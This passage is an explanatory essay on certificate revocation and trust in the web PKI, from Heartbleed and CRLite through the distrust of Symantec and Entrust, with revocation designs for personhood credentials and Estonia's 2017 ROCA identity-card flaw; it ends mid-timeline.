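On 7 April 2014 the OpenSSL project, whose encryption software ran on a large share of web servers, released a fix for a bug called Heartbleed. A visitor's software could test a connection by sending a short message and stating its length, and the server would send the message back. Vulnerable versions did not check that the stated length matched the message. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 65,535, and receive whatever was next to that byte in the server's memory, which sometimes included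 the private key. OpenSSL did not log these messages, so no server's owner could rule out that the key had been stolen. Each owner had to install the fix, get a certificate with a new key, and revoke the old certificate.

In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues tracked certificates using roughly weekly scans of the internet. They found 107,712 exposed certificates among the million most popular domains. Three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, owners had replaced 27% of those certificates and revoked less than 13%.

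Owners had not revoked 60% of the certificates they replaced because of Heartbleed. A fifth of those unrevoked certificates were valid for at least two more years, and a few until 2020. About 4% of the replacements used the same key as before, which made them pointless.

Ninety-five percent of the CAs signed a fresh revocation list at least once a day, so they were not causing the delay. Revocations fell every weekend, which suggests that the process depended on people to act.

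Netcraft's *Keys left unchanged in many Heartbleed replacement certificates* counted affected sites instead. About 57% had done nothing, and another 21% had a new key but had not revoked the old certificate. The two counts are hard to compare. Fotouhi Tehrani, Osterweil and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI*, found that studies of this kind disagree mostly because of how researchers set them up. Zhang and colleagues also had to infer from a server's later behaviour whether it had ever been vulnerable. But even on Netcraft's figures, at most about a fifth of sites had revoked their old certificates.

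This is partly because revocation protects a site's visitors, while the owner has to do the work and the CA has to pay for the bandwidth. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) cites Cloudflare's estimate that the Heartbleed revocations added $400,000 to one CA's monthly bill. StartCom issued certificates for free but charged $24.90 to revoke one.

### How browsers behaved

Liu and colleagues also tested whether browsers act on published revocations. They built 244 test cases with certificates that were revoked or whose status was unavailable, and tried them in 30 combinations of browser and operating system. At default settings, no browser both checked every certificate in the chain and refused to connect when a certificate's status was unavailable. Internet Explorer came closest. Firefox ignored revocation lists and, for ordinary sites, requested the status of only the site's own certificate.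 Chrome mostly checked "extended validation" certificates, for which the CA investigates the owner more thoroughly.

No mobile browser checked whether certificates had been revoked. On Android, both the built-in browser and Chrome requested a stapled revocation status from sites, but opened the page even when the status was "revoked".

Liu and colleagues describe a stalemate in which site owners argued that revoking certificates was pointless because browsers rarely checked for revocation, while browser makers argued that checking was pointless because owners rarely revoked.

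### The three million certificates of 2020

Let's Encrypt, a free CA that opened in 2015, automated the work that owners had neglected. Its customers' servers request and renew certificates without human help. A site's owner can publish a record that lists the CAs allowed to issue certificates for the site, and in early 2020 Let's Encrypt found a bug in how it checked these records. When a certificate covered several domain names, the software could check one name several times and skip the others.

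Let's Encrypt announced that it would revoke more than 3 million certificates, which industry rules required it to do within five days. According to *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021), it revoked 1.7 million. It left the rest in force because their owners had not yet replaced them and revoking them would have broken working sites.

The decision was defensible, since a skipped check is much less serious than a stolen key and the remaining certificates would expire within 90 days. But it also meant that a CA with enough customers could decide a rule was too disruptive to enforce. Browsers later stopped trusting Entrust, partly because it revoked certificates late. Feisty Duck's *Mozilla fixes certificate revocation checking* reports that in March 2025 Mozilla changed its root programme's policy to press CAs to revoke on time and prepare for mass revocations.

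### Lists that fit inside the browser

Browser makers could avoid the soft-fail problem by sending revocations to users in advance. Google has done this since 2013. It collects the CAs' lists, selects the revocations it considers most important, and sends them to every copy of Chrome. In 2015 this selection covered 0.35% of all revocations. Ten years later it covered about 1% (35,000 out of four million), according to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025).

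A short list is enough for an emergency like the one with the eMudhra keys, but choosing which ordinary revocations to include is guesswork, because CAs give no reason for about half of them and some owners would rather not admit that a key was stolen.

CRLite, Mozilla's own system, covers them all. It combines the CAs' lists of revoked certificates with the Certificate Transparency logs, which tell Mozilla which certificates exist. In November 2024 there were roughly 900 million valid certificates and 8 million revoked ones. A simple version of the method would work like this:

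1. Mozilla builds a compact filter that flags every revoked certificate but also flags about one valid certificate in 64 by mistake. The filter takes six bits per revoked certificate, or 48 million bits.
2. Mozilla runs all the valid certificates through the filter and finds the roughly 14 million false alarms.
3. It adds one bit for each of the 22 million flagged certificates, to separate the revoked ones from the false alarms.

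The total is 70 million bits, or just under 9 MB. Schanck got it down to 6.7 MB by handling each CA's certificates separately, since some CAs revoke far more than others.

Firefox has used CRLite on desktop computers since version 137, released in April 2025, and Mozilla has since prepared it for Android. Users download about 300 kB a day, a thousandth of what they would need to download all the CAs' revocation lists daily. The browser checks each site's certificate on the user's machine, so the check doesn't reveal the site to anyone else. In Schanck's test, the data covered 93% of the certificates that users encountered.

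### The end of live queries

With a full list on the user's machine, Firefox no longer had to check most certificates with CAs. The median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56 to 40 milliseconds as CRLite took over 80% of the checks.

Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. At its peak that year, the service handled 340 billion queries a month. The main reason for the shutdown was privacy, according to *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025). Each query told the CA which site someone at a particular IP address was visiting. Let's Encrypt did not keep this information, but it could have stored some by accident, or a government could have forced it to. The queries also usually travelled unencrypted, so anyone along the route could read them. Fox-IT had used the same kind of query to count DigiNotar's victims in Iran.

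### Certificates that expire sooner

Expiry does not depend on any message reaching the browser. Even curl, Git and the other programs that ignored eMudhra's revocations check the expiry date by default. The first industry rules allowed certificates to last 60 months, but by 2025 the limit had fallen to 398 days.

In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to cut the limit in steps. Apple proposed the change. Of the 30 CAs that took part, 25 voted in favour, eMudhra among them, and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted yes, as recorded in CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). The CA DigiCert lists the steps:

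| Date of issue | Longest permitted life |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The 200-day limit is therefore in force as of December 2026, and the next cut is three months away. Let's Encrypt is moving ahead of the schedule. Its default is still 90 days, but it offers six-day certificates to anyone who wants them. The default will fall to 64 days on 10 February 2027, as Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) confirmed in October, and to 45 days on 16 February 2028, according to Heise's *Web PKI*.

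If a key leaks at a random moment and nobody revokes the certificate, the thief can use it for an average of 199 days under the old limit and about 24 under the final one. The ballot's sponsors also argued that a certificate is accurate on the day the CA signs it but grows less reliable afterwards, for instance when somebody sells the domain, and that short lifetimes let the whole web change algorithms quickly if one turns out to be weak. Because nobody could foresee every effect, the sponsors spread the cuts over several years so that the plan could be changed along the way.

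The limits apply only to website certificates, not to intermediates such as eMudhra's. APNIC's piece objects that an attack can be over in minutes, so even a one-week validity period is too long to prevent it. Frequent expiry also burdens website owners who still renew by hand, because they will have to remember to do it about eight times a year under the 47-day limit.

### Cancelling a credential that names nobody

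Alice's personhood credential may also need cancelling early. Someone could steal her phone, or the tax office could discover that she had enrolled twice.

A live query would be worse for Alice's privacy than OCSP was for web users'. On the web, a visitor's browser queries the CA about a site whose name is already public, and the CA learns only the visitor's internet address. The forum would have to ask the tax office about Alice herself, so the office would find out that she had joined. The forum would also need a number that identifies her credential, and other sites could match that number with their own records.

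The forum can ban Alice without revocation by blocking her pseudonym. But it can't have the office cancel her credential everywhere, because neither of them can tell whose pseudonym it is. The office knows who enrolled, but it can't put Alice's secret number on a revocation list because it signed that number without seeing it.

One solution is to sign a second number, called a revocation number, into the credential. The office knows this number, and her phone hides it from sites as far as possible. There are two main ways to check it. A third approach omits the number and relies on the credential expiring.

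**Status lists.** The office publishes a row of bits, one for each credential, and changes a bit from 0 to 1 to cancel the credential at that position. For 50 million holders, the file is 6.25 MB before compression. A site downloads the whole file, so the office can't tell whom the site is checking. But Alice has to show her position, so two sites that share records can tell she is the same person. The office could give each holder 30 single-use credentials at a time, each with its own position, but then the list would grow to 188 MB, and a site could still identify Alice by passing her position to the office. A zero-knowledge proof that some valid position is hers would avoid both problems but require more computation.

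A **cryptographic accumulator** compresses the whole set of valid credentials into one number. Suppose three holders have the revocation numbers 7, 11 and 17, and Alice's is 7. The office starts with 2, raises it to the power of each number in turn, and publishes the remainder after division by 77, which is 72. Alice's phone stores a "witness", the result of the same calculation without her number, which is 51. Raising 51 to the power of 7 and dividing by 77 leaves a remainder of 72, so her credential is in the set. Her phone uses a zero-knowledge proof to show the site that it holds a matching witness and revocation number, without revealing anything else.

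To cancel number 17, the office publishes a new value, 18, calculated from only the remaining numbers, 7 and 11. Alice's phone updates its witness to 46, and 46 to the power of 7 leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 77. The cancelled holder would need a number whose 17th power leaves the same remainder. With numbers of realistic size, finding one is impractical for anyone who can't factor the much larger number used in place of 77. The method therefore depends on the kind of mathematics that AI and quantum computers threaten.

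Accumulators give the best privacy, but every phone has to process every cancellation. If the office cancels 1% of 50 million credentials a year, each phone has to process about 1,400 updates a day. If Alice's phone has been off for a month, it has to process about 41,000 before she can prove anything.

**Short expiry.** The office signs credentials that last a few weeks and stops renewing those it wants to cancel. Many credentials have to share an expiry date, since an exact time would identify Alice almost as well as a serial number. The renewed credential has to contain the same secret number as the old one. Otherwise she would get new pseudonyms with each renewal, and every ban would lapse. Her phone can prove that the two numbers match without revealing them.

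| | Status list | Accumulator | Short expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy towards sites | Weak unless the phone hides the position | Strong | Strong if many holders share a date |
| What the issuer sees | Downloads of the whole list | Phones fetching updates | When each holder renews |
| Time until a cancellation works | Until sites fetch the next list | Until sites fetch the next value | Up to the credential's full life |
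| Main cost | Large files, or heavier proofs | Updates on every phone, heavier proofs | Constant renewals by every holder |

None of the three helps if an intruder steals the office's signing key and keeps making new credentials. They also do little about renting, since an owner who rents out a credential can keep renewing it. And if the office has to cancel a large share of its credentials at once, as Estonia did with its identity cards in 2017, it will face the same pressure to hold back that Let's Encrypt did.

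### Fifty million holders and thirty days

If the tax office gave 50 million people credentials that last 30 days, and every phone renewed on the last day, the office would handle about 1.7 million renewals a day, or 19 a second. That load is small compared with the more than 140,000 queries a second that Let's Encrypt's OCSP service answered at its peak. The main expense would be helping people whose renewals fail. If one renewal in a thousand failed, about 1,700 people a day would need support, and some of them would have to visit an office.

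Phones should not wait until the last day to renew, because any outage would then lock people out at once. If they renew with ten days left, each one renews every 20 days and the load rises to 2.5 million renewals a day, but the office can be offline for ten days before anyone loses access. After that, 2.5 million credentials expire every day, so a two-week outage would leave 10 million people, a fifth of all holders, unable to prove to a website that they are human.

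A thief who can't renew a stolen credential can use it for at most 30 days. He can renew it unless Alice reports the theft or the phone demands a PIN or fingerprint that he doesn't have. If malware has copied the credential without her knowledge, the office may notice when two phones try to renew under the same enrolment.

Any accounts the thief has opened will outlast the credential unless sites regularly ask for fresh proof. But if they do, an outage at the office also locks people out of accounts they already have. A site could compromise by asking for fresh proof only before risky actions, such as posting hundreds of messages in an hour.

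### A monthly chance to refuse

Short-lived credentials have advantages for people as well as websites. Nobody has to publish a list of cancelled credentials, sites don't have to download one, and phones don't have to process other people's cancellations. If someone dies and nobody tells the office, the credential lapses as long as renewal requires the holder to act. The office could also replace a weak algorithm within a month, which matters more after the cryptographic discoveries of 2026.

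But short-lived credentials would also make it easier for a government to silence a journalist. To cancel a five-year credential, the government has to order the issuing office to revoke it, and the revocation appears on a list or at least in the published count. If credentials last 30 days, the office can instead ignore her phone's next renewal request. She can't easily tell this from a server fault, and within a month every site that requires fresh proof will turn her away. If phones renew every 20 days, the office has about 18 chances a year to do this to each holder.

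A website that one CA turns away can go to another, but Alice may have only one issuer.

Some people would also lose access by accident. Someone who spends six weeks in hospital with their phone off comes home to an expired credential. This does little harm if the office keeps the enrolment open and renews the credential when the phone comes back on, but if expiry ends the enrolment, the patient has to apply again in person.

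Cryptography could take the choice away from the office. Alice's phone could prove in zero knowledge that it holds an unexpired credential and receive a new one without revealing whose it is. The office could then refuse her only by refusing everybody. But it also could not refuse a thief who took her phone, because turning away a thief and turning away a critic are technically the same act.

If the office keeps the power to refuse renewal, the law has to restrict it. The law could require the office to renew unless the holder has died, reported a theft or turned out to be enrolled twice. If the office refused, it would have to send Alice a signed refusal with a reason, which she could take to court. Ignoring her request would break the law. These protections depend on the courts, and they are weakest in the countries where a journalist would need them most.

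The office could also issue twelve credentials at once, each valid for a different month. Alice would then have up to a year of credentials on her phone to get her through a long outage or a hostile change of government. A thief who copied them could use them for just as long, unless the office also ran a status list or an accumulator to cancel them.

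## Symantec, Entrust and the power to withdraw trust

A holder may be able to go to court if an issuer wrongly refuses to renew a credential, but an issuer that is careless about whom it signs for mostly endangers people who never dealt with it. Their main protection is that relying parties can stop accepting the issuer's credentials. On the web, browser makers make that decision for their users. They stopped trusting DigiNotar, a small CA, within days of each other, but they continued to trust Symantec, the largest CA in the world, for three years after Google first caught it issuing unauthorised certificates.

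### Test certificates at Symantec

Symantec, a US security company, became the largest CA by buying older ones. It paid $1.28 billion for VeriSign's certificate business in 2010, as Mueller recounts in *The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures*. In January 2015 Symantec accounted for more than 30% of all valid website certificates.

That September, Google discovered that Thawte, one of Symantec's brands, had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. Symantec replied that it had issued 23 such certificates as tests, covering five organisations. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several more after a few minutes of searching the Certificate Transparency logs. Symantec looked again and reported another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for unregistered domains. Google made Symantec log every new certificate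 from 1 June 2016, almost two years before it demanded the same of all CAs.

On 19 January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, listed another 270 or so suspicious certificates he had found in the logs, all containing the word "test" or "example". Symantec traced 127 of them to CrossCert, a South Korean company. CrossCert was one of four partners that Symantec allowed to check applicants and issue certificates on its behalf.

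Symantec's explanation, given in *Symantec Response T* (Medin, 2017), was that its software had flagged the certificates, but CrossCert's managers had authorised staff to override the warnings. Most warnings were false alarms, so staff routinely cleared them. Symantec relied on outside auditors to supervise its partners, but CrossCert's auditor had left some of the company's issuing CAs out of its sample to save money and had not mentioned this in its report.

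Google put the number of badly issued certificates at 30,000 or more, while Symantec insisted on 127. Symantec counted the certificates it knew to be wrong, and Google seems to have counted every certificate that depended on checks by one of Symantec's four partners. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* (2017) reports that one partner, CrossCert, had issued more than 10,000 certificates and the other three more than 20,000. Nobody showed that most of the 30,000 named the wrong owner, but nobody could vouch for them, because the only evidence for three of the partners was their own records.

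Industry rules required CAs to revoke any certificate they had not issued properly. Symantec refused to revoke all 30,000, arguing that this would disrupt customers where there was no clear security risk. It offered to recheck the certificates instead.

### Removing a third of the market

In March 2017 Google proposed that Chrome limit the lifetime of the Symantec certificates it accepted, in stages, to 33 months, then 27, and eventually nine. Chrome would also stop displaying the company names in Symantec's extended-validation certificates for at least a year.

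Google gave several reasons for not removing Symantec at once. People would see so many warnings that they would learn to ignore them. If only one browser acted, its users would blame the browser. And some sites served old devices that recognised few CAs other than Symantec's older brands.

Site owners objected in the public discussion that followed. One, who had already lost his certificates when browsers removed the CA StartCom, said Google was hurting innocent bystanders and should make Symantec redo its checks instead. Another participant replied that once a CA has proved untrustworthy, nobody can rely on anything it has signed. A developer pointed out that the plan was gradual only for Google, since someone with a single site would see it work normally until a new version of Chrome broke it.

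The final plan, which Google settled in July, replaced the shrinking lifetimes with fixed dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2017 | Another company takes over issuing, and Chrome will reject anything Symantec's old systems sign after this date |
| 17 April 2018 | Chrome rejects Symantec certificates issued before 1 June 2016 |
| 23 October 2018 | Chrome rejects all remaining certificates from the old systems |

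The oldest certificates lost trust first because Symantec had not been required to log them, so outsiders could not check them. Mozilla had proposed 1 December 2017 for that step. Markham (2017) reported in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* that Google chose April because October would have given site owners too little notice and many companies freeze system changes around the end of the year.

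Symantec chose to sell its certificate business to its rival DigiCert, agreeing in August 2017 to take about $950 million in cash and a stake of roughly 30% in DigiCert (Symantec, 2017). It lost its place as a CA but was paid well for leaving, a mild penalty compared with DigiNotar's bankruptcy.

Symantec's customers were slow to replace their certificates. In December 2017 Rapid7 (2017) scanned the internet and found nearly 525,000 certificates that would fail at the April cut-off. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla Delay Distrust with Continued Symantec Certificate Use* reported that in July 2018, 3.5% of the million most popular sites still had certificates that browsers were about to reject. In October the figure was still well over 1%, even though DigiCert was replacing the certificates for free, and Mozilla (2018) postponed the last step of withdrawing trust in Firefox. Google (2018)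 let companies switch off Chrome's block on their own computers until January 2019.

### Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock

Entrust, another large American CA, lost Chrome's trust in 2024 because it kept breaking rules and promises, although nobody had stolen a key from it. That spring, it found that more than 20,000 of its extended-validation certificates lacked a required link to its own policies. The rules gave it five days to revoke them, but it left many in force for much longer.

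*Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* (Dickson, 2024) lists Google's reasons. Entrust had broken industry rules, sometimes deliberately. It had reported incidents late and incompletely, failed to find their causes, and often blamed others. The pattern went back more than six years. Entrust promised to improve in two reports, but they did not persuade Google that anything would change.

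This time Chrome used a gentler method. It rejected only Entrust certificates that first appeared in a log after 11 November 2024 and accepted older ones until they expired, so site owners had up to 398 days to find another CA. Chrome uses the log's date because the CA writes the date in the certificate and can falsify it. Srivastava, Grindal and Mueller describe in *Web PKI and the Private Governance of Trust on the Internet* how the Chinese CA WoSign backdated certificates this way and browsers removed it too. Chrome's method leaves any false certificates already issued in force, so it suits a CA whose past work browser makers still trust, and Google no longer trusted Symantec's.

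Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo in January 2025. By September, Sectigo had moved more than half a million certificates to its own platform, and it said the purchase had doubled its enterprise operations (Sectigo, 2025). Symantec had likewise sold its certificate business to DigiCert. Both removals made a surviving CA larger and therefore harder to remove. The buyer is also not always more careful than the seller. Four months after the purchase, Sectigo cross-signed eMudhra's weak keys.

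On 30 May 2025 Google announced the same treatment for Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, with a cut-off two months later. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites repeated compliance failures, unmet commitments and no measurable progress, but describes no incident. It also lists the issuer names that site owners can look for in their certificates, including the name of Taiwan's cabinet.

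CAs in this position often argue that a violation had no effect on security. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025) rejects this defence because the rules contain no such exception. A better reason to reject it is that outsiders cannot watch a CA guard its keys, but they can see whether it includes a required link and meets a five-day deadline. If it fails at these tasks, they have little reason to trust it with the ones they cannot see. The inference is reasonable but imperfect, since eMudhra passed its audits and still made keys that anyone could guess.

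### Why careful CAs earn no more

A website pays its CA, but the visitors suffer if a CA signs a false certificate.

Suppose a bank can pay $200 a year to a careful CA or $10 to a careless one. Browsers accept both certificates and show the same page. The extra $190 buys the bank almost no extra safety, because an intruder who takes over the careless CA can forge a certificate in the bank's name whichever CA the bank uses. The bank does have a reason to avoid a CA that browsers might remove, but for many years that was a reason to choose a large CA rather than a careful one.

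CAs saw early on that price competition could drive out careful checks, and the established CAs also had profits to protect. The CA/Browser Forum grew out of a meeting that the CA Comodo called in 2005. One participant told Srivastava and colleagues that the aim was to "come up with a plan to kill" the cheapest certificates, for which a CA checks only that the applicant controls the domain name.

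In *Security Economics in the HTTPS Value Chain* (2013), Asghari, van Eeten and colleagues found that a few sellers dominated the certificate market, prices varied widely, and there was still little of the expected price competition. This would make sense if buyers were paying for a CA too big for browsers to remove.

Let's Encrypt then made basic certificates free. Srivastava and colleagues sampled a million web pages in January 2023 and retrieved certificates from 487,476 of them. Let's Encrypt had issued 62% of those certificates, but its exact share is uncertain because more than half the pages had no certificate or took over ten seconds to load. Commercial CAs turned to selling certificates that name the company behind a site, which are harder to automate, and to bundling certificates with other services.

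Srivastava and colleagues cite one estimate of $160 million for the whole commercial market in 2023. DigiCert had paid nearly six times that in cash for Symantec's business alone, so either the market shrank sharply or the estimate is too low. An interviewee said audits can cost a CA $150,000 a year, which is a heavy burden for a small one.

Donors, including Google and Mozilla, fund Let's Encrypt, so it has no reason to skimp on checks to win sales. But its success leaves commercial CAs with less income to spend on security and concentrates much of the web's trust in one organisation.

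### Two CAs and one country

Azevedo, Scheid and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization*, studied about 232,000 popular sites in February 2025. The sites belonged to the EU and to the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa). Their counts give these shares:

| CA | EU sites | BRICS sites |
|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt | 41% | 42% |
| Google Trust Services | 19% | 20% |
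| Sectigo | 10% | 6% |
| DigiCert | 8% | 6% |
| GlobalSign | Under 4% | 13% |

American CAs issued 76% of the certificates for EU sites and 78% of those for BRICS sites. The true shares are higher, because the study counts Sectigo as British although its headquarters are in Arizona. CAs within the EU issued only 14% of the certificates for EU sites. Chinese CAs issued 23% of the certificates for Chinese sites, and Russian CAs issued 0.24% of those for Russian sites.

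These shares overstate how much sites depend on any one company, because a site with automated renewal can switch CAs in minutes. They matter more when a whole country loses access. After Western countries imposed sanctions over the war in Ukraine, foreign CAs revoked the certificates of many Russian sites. The Russian government set up its own CA, but Chrome and Firefox do not accept it, so people need a different browser to open sites that use it.

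### Browser makers as regulators

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla run the main root programmes and make the final decision on whether to trust a CA. Mueller calls browser vendors the "true root authorities" of the web. They set conditions, demand audits, investigate incidents and expel CAs. Governments that run CAs have to satisfy the root programmes like any other operator.

Browser makers can impose rules on CAs without their agreement, as they did after a vote in 2019. Google had asked the CA/Browser Forum to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to about 13 months. All seven browser makers that took part voted in favour, but only 35% of the CAs did, so the proposal failed. Site owners, who would have to renew certificates more often, had no vote. Apple then announced that it would enforce the shorter limit anyway, and Mozilla and Google followed. Srivastava and colleagues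 suggest that the browser makers were acting for the wider public, while the CAs were protecting private interests.

Google can remove any CA from Chrome, and it also runs the second-largest CA in the table above. Few industries would let a regulator compete with the firms it regulates. There is no sign that Google removed Symantec or Entrust to win their customers. The evidence against both was public, Mozilla helped shape the Symantec plan, and Apple later adopted its own. But *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) exempted a few independently run intermediate CAs under Symantec's roots, including one run by Google. Separate audits justified the exemption, but it would have looked less self-interested if an outside regulator had granted it.

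Chrome's test for keeping a CA is whether its value to users exceeds the risk it poses. Google applies this test itself, and an expelled CA has no independent body to appeal to. The main restraint on a browser maker is that users may leave if too many sites stop working. This discourages arbitrary removals, but it also protects the largest CAs.

### The fight over Article 45

The European Union has tried to give governments some of this power. Its revised eIDAS regulation, the EU law on electronic identity and trust services, came into force in May 2024. Under Article 45, browsers must recognise "qualified" website certificates, which name the company or public body behind a site, and show users the verified name. Only providers supervised by a national authority can issue these certificates.

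Supporters argued that shoppers should be able to see who runs an online shop. Chrome and Firefox had stopped showing company names in the address bar in 2019. Supporters also objected to a few American companies deciding who may vouch for European websites. A national supervisor acts under published law, and a provider that loses its status can challenge the decision in court. The figures on concentration support the concern that Europe depends on a few American companies.

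Hundreds of security researchers signed an open letter against the draft in November 2023, and Mozilla campaigned against it. They mainly feared interception. If any of the 27 member states pressed a provider it supervised to sign a false certificate for an email service, browsers would have to accept it, and that state could read the email of people in other countries too. The draft also barred browsers from adding their own security requirements to the EU's, which might have stopped them from requiring that certificates be publicly logged.

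Past cases made both dangers plausible. In 2019 Kazakhstan told its citizens to install a government root certificate that would let the state read their encrypted traffic, and browser makers blocked it. DigiNotar had passed repeated audits under the European standards for qualified signatures, so official supervision did not guarantee security.

The final law included some concessions. Its preamble says browser makers remain free to choose how they authenticate domains and encrypt traffic. They may act against particular certificates if they have substantiated concerns about a security breach, but they must notify the European Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and lets the provider keep its status, it asks the browser maker to lift the measures.

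A browser can meet most of both sides' demands by using two certificates. An ordinary certificate, from a CA on the browser's own list, secures the connection, and the qualified certificate only supplies the name the browser displays. A state that forged a qualified certificate could then show a false company name but could not read anyone's traffic.

The law is harder to apply to misconduct that builds up over years. eMudhra's weak keys would clearly count as a security breach, but Entrust's repeated broken promises might not, because they made no particular certificate dangerous. A browser maker that wanted to stop recognising a qualified provider over such a record could end up in a dispute with the provider's government.

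### Who would keep the list of personhood issuers

A small forum that has to choose its own personhood issuers cannot inspect fifty national tax offices, so it will probably copy someone else's list, just as a lot of software copies Mozilla's list of CAs. Whoever keeps the most popular list will then decide which issuers thousands of sites accept.

Browser and phone makers could easily distribute such a list, but several of them also sell identity products or run social platforms, so they would face the same conflict of interest as Google. Governments could keep the list instead, as member states do for the European wallet. But a government could require sites to accept its own issuer, then use that issuer to create fake citizens for propaganda. The two-certificate solution would not help here. A browser can check who controls a domain without relying on the qualified certificate, but a forum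 has no second way to check that Alice is a person.

An independent body would be safer if it published its evidence, heard the issuer before removing it, and allowed an appeal. Credential holders should have votes on the body, since they would lose the most if an issuer were removed.

Sites would have more reason to care about an issuer's quality than buyers of website certificates do, because a forum that accepts a careless issuer gets the fake accounts itself. But a site that sells advertising may welcome an issuer that brings in many new users and checks few of them. Paying issuers for each person they enroll, similar to how Britain paid identity providers, would also reward them for overlooking duplicates.

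### Removing an issuer with 20 million holders

Suppose Alice's tax office has enrolled 20 million people and has become careless about duplicates. The forum can remove the office only by turning away everyone it enrolled, nearly all of whom are honest. The office knows this, so it has little reason to fear removal.

Another issuer could enrol these people again, but at ten minutes per appointment, that would take 3.3 million hours. A thousand clerks working seven hours a day would need 476 working days, or almost two years. Symantec's customers could get a free replacement online, but many still missed deadlines they had known about for a year. Unlike them, Alice did not choose her issuer, and she has no way of knowing whether it checks for duplicates.

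The method that Chrome used for Entrust would spare her. The forum would keep accepting people who enrolled before a certain date and refuse anyone who enrolled later. If credentials last only 30 days, the cut-off has to depend on the date of enrolment, because a cut-off based on the date of issue would shut out every holder within a month. The office could not be trusted to report the enrolment date honestly, so the date would have to come from a public log. Even then, the existing duplicates would remain, and a citizen who came of age after the cut-off could not get in.

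Google's first plan for Symantec suggests a milder penalty, reducing what each of the issuer's credentials allows. The forum could allow one account per credential from this office instead of three. It can do this without identifying anyone, because each proof shows which issuer signed the credential. If 1% of the office's credentials are duplicates, they could open 200,000 extra accounts instead of 600,000, and Alice would keep one account. The list's keeper could announce further cuts on fixed dates and cancel them if auditors confirm that the office has repaired its checks. The office would then face complaints from its citizens well before anyone had to exclude them.

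Full removal is a believable threat only if holders have somewhere else to go. The list's keeper could require every large issuer to name in advance a successor with staff and offices in the same country. The successor could not just reuse the old enrolment records, because nobody trusts them. Google faced a similar problem when DigiCert took over from Symantec, and it limited new certificates that relied on Symantec's old checks to 13 months. As with an ordinary renewal, the successor should also sign the secret number already on Alice's phone, so that accounts and bans carry over.

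The keeper of a list may also have to remove an issuer for political reasons. If sanctions forced the keeper to drop Russia's only issuer, ordinary Russians would be unable to prove they were human to any site that used the list, including sites where they criticised their own government. They could not solve this by switching browsers.

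## Estonia's 2017 identity-card flaw

In November 2017 Estonia, a country of 1.3 million people, blocked the electronic functions of 760,000 identity cards. The cards used chips from the German company Infineon, whose software had generated weak keys. There was no sign of a theft, and the police, who issue the cards, had enrolled the holders properly. Estonia had to give about half its people new keys while they still needed the old ones every day.

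### What the card does

Citizens must have a card, and its chip holds two key pairs. The holder uses one with a four-digit PIN to log in to websites, and the other with a five-digit PIN to sign documents. Since 2000 these signatures have had the same legal force as handwritten ones. People use the card to file taxes, see medical records, bank, run companies and vote. Nearly 5,000 public and private services rely on it, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018). For most of these services, paper and face-to-face checks are no longer an acceptable substitute.

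The Police and Border Guard Board issues the cards, and a private CA called SK signed their certificates. Gemalto, a Dutch company, made the cards until the end of 2018.

Each certificate on the card contains the holder's name and national identification number, and in 2017 anyone could look certificates up in a public directory.

### Primes from a short list

An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes, like 33 (3 × 11) in the earlier example. Each prime in Estonia's cards was 1,024 bits long. A chip can find one by picking random numbers and testing whether they are prime, but this is slow on a card. Infineon's software used a formula instead, probably to save time.

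Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, worked out the formula without seeing the software, from statistical patterns in a large number of keys. They called the flaw ROCA, after the paper's title. Every prime had the form

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where M is a known product of small primes, "mod M" means the remainder after division by M, and the chip chose only k and a.

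Suppose M is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. Primes larger than 7 can leave 48 different remainders when divided by 210, but powers of 65,537 leave only 12: 1, 17, 47, 79, 83, 109, 121, 143, 151, 167, 169 and 173. Suppose the chip generates the primes 227 (210 + 17) and 293 (210 + 83) and publishes their product, 66,511. An attacker who tries only numbers with one of the 12 remainders, starting at 17, reaches 227 on the 13th try. Trying every prime above 7 would take 45 tries. The product also reveals the flaw, because it always leaves one of the same 12 remainders, in this case 151.

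In the real keys M was 971 bits long, so each prime contained about 309 random bits instead of roughly a thousand, which is still far too many to guess. But an older method by the mathematician Don Coppersmith can calculate the rest of a prime from about half the information in it. Nemec and colleagues dropped some factors from M, so that the remainder had far fewer possible values but still supplied just over half of the information in the prime. That left at most 21 billion guesses, each taking a fifth of a second.

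Breaking a key would take one processor core up to 141 years, or a thousand cores up to 51 days. It would cost at most $40,305 on rented computers, and half that on average. Somebody with their own machines would pay up to $944 for electricity. Recognising a flawed key took microseconds. The danger depended oddly on key length, and a 3,072-bit key from the same software would have taken more than 10²⁵ years to break.

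A single forged signature could transfer a company, and breaking the key needed to forge one would have cost $20,000. Breaking one key on each of the 750,000 cards would have cost $15 billion, which made impersonating the whole country impractical. Officials called the risk theoretical, but the security writer Schneier (2017), in *Security Flaw in Estonian National ID Card*, guessed that it was worse than they were saying. The published costs support his guess, although nobody has found a case of misuse.

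Infineon's library had passed demanding security certifications. According to Nemec and colleagues, developers who built certified products on it received its compiled code but not its source code.

### From the notice to the suspension

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 August 2017 | The researchers notify the Information System Authority |
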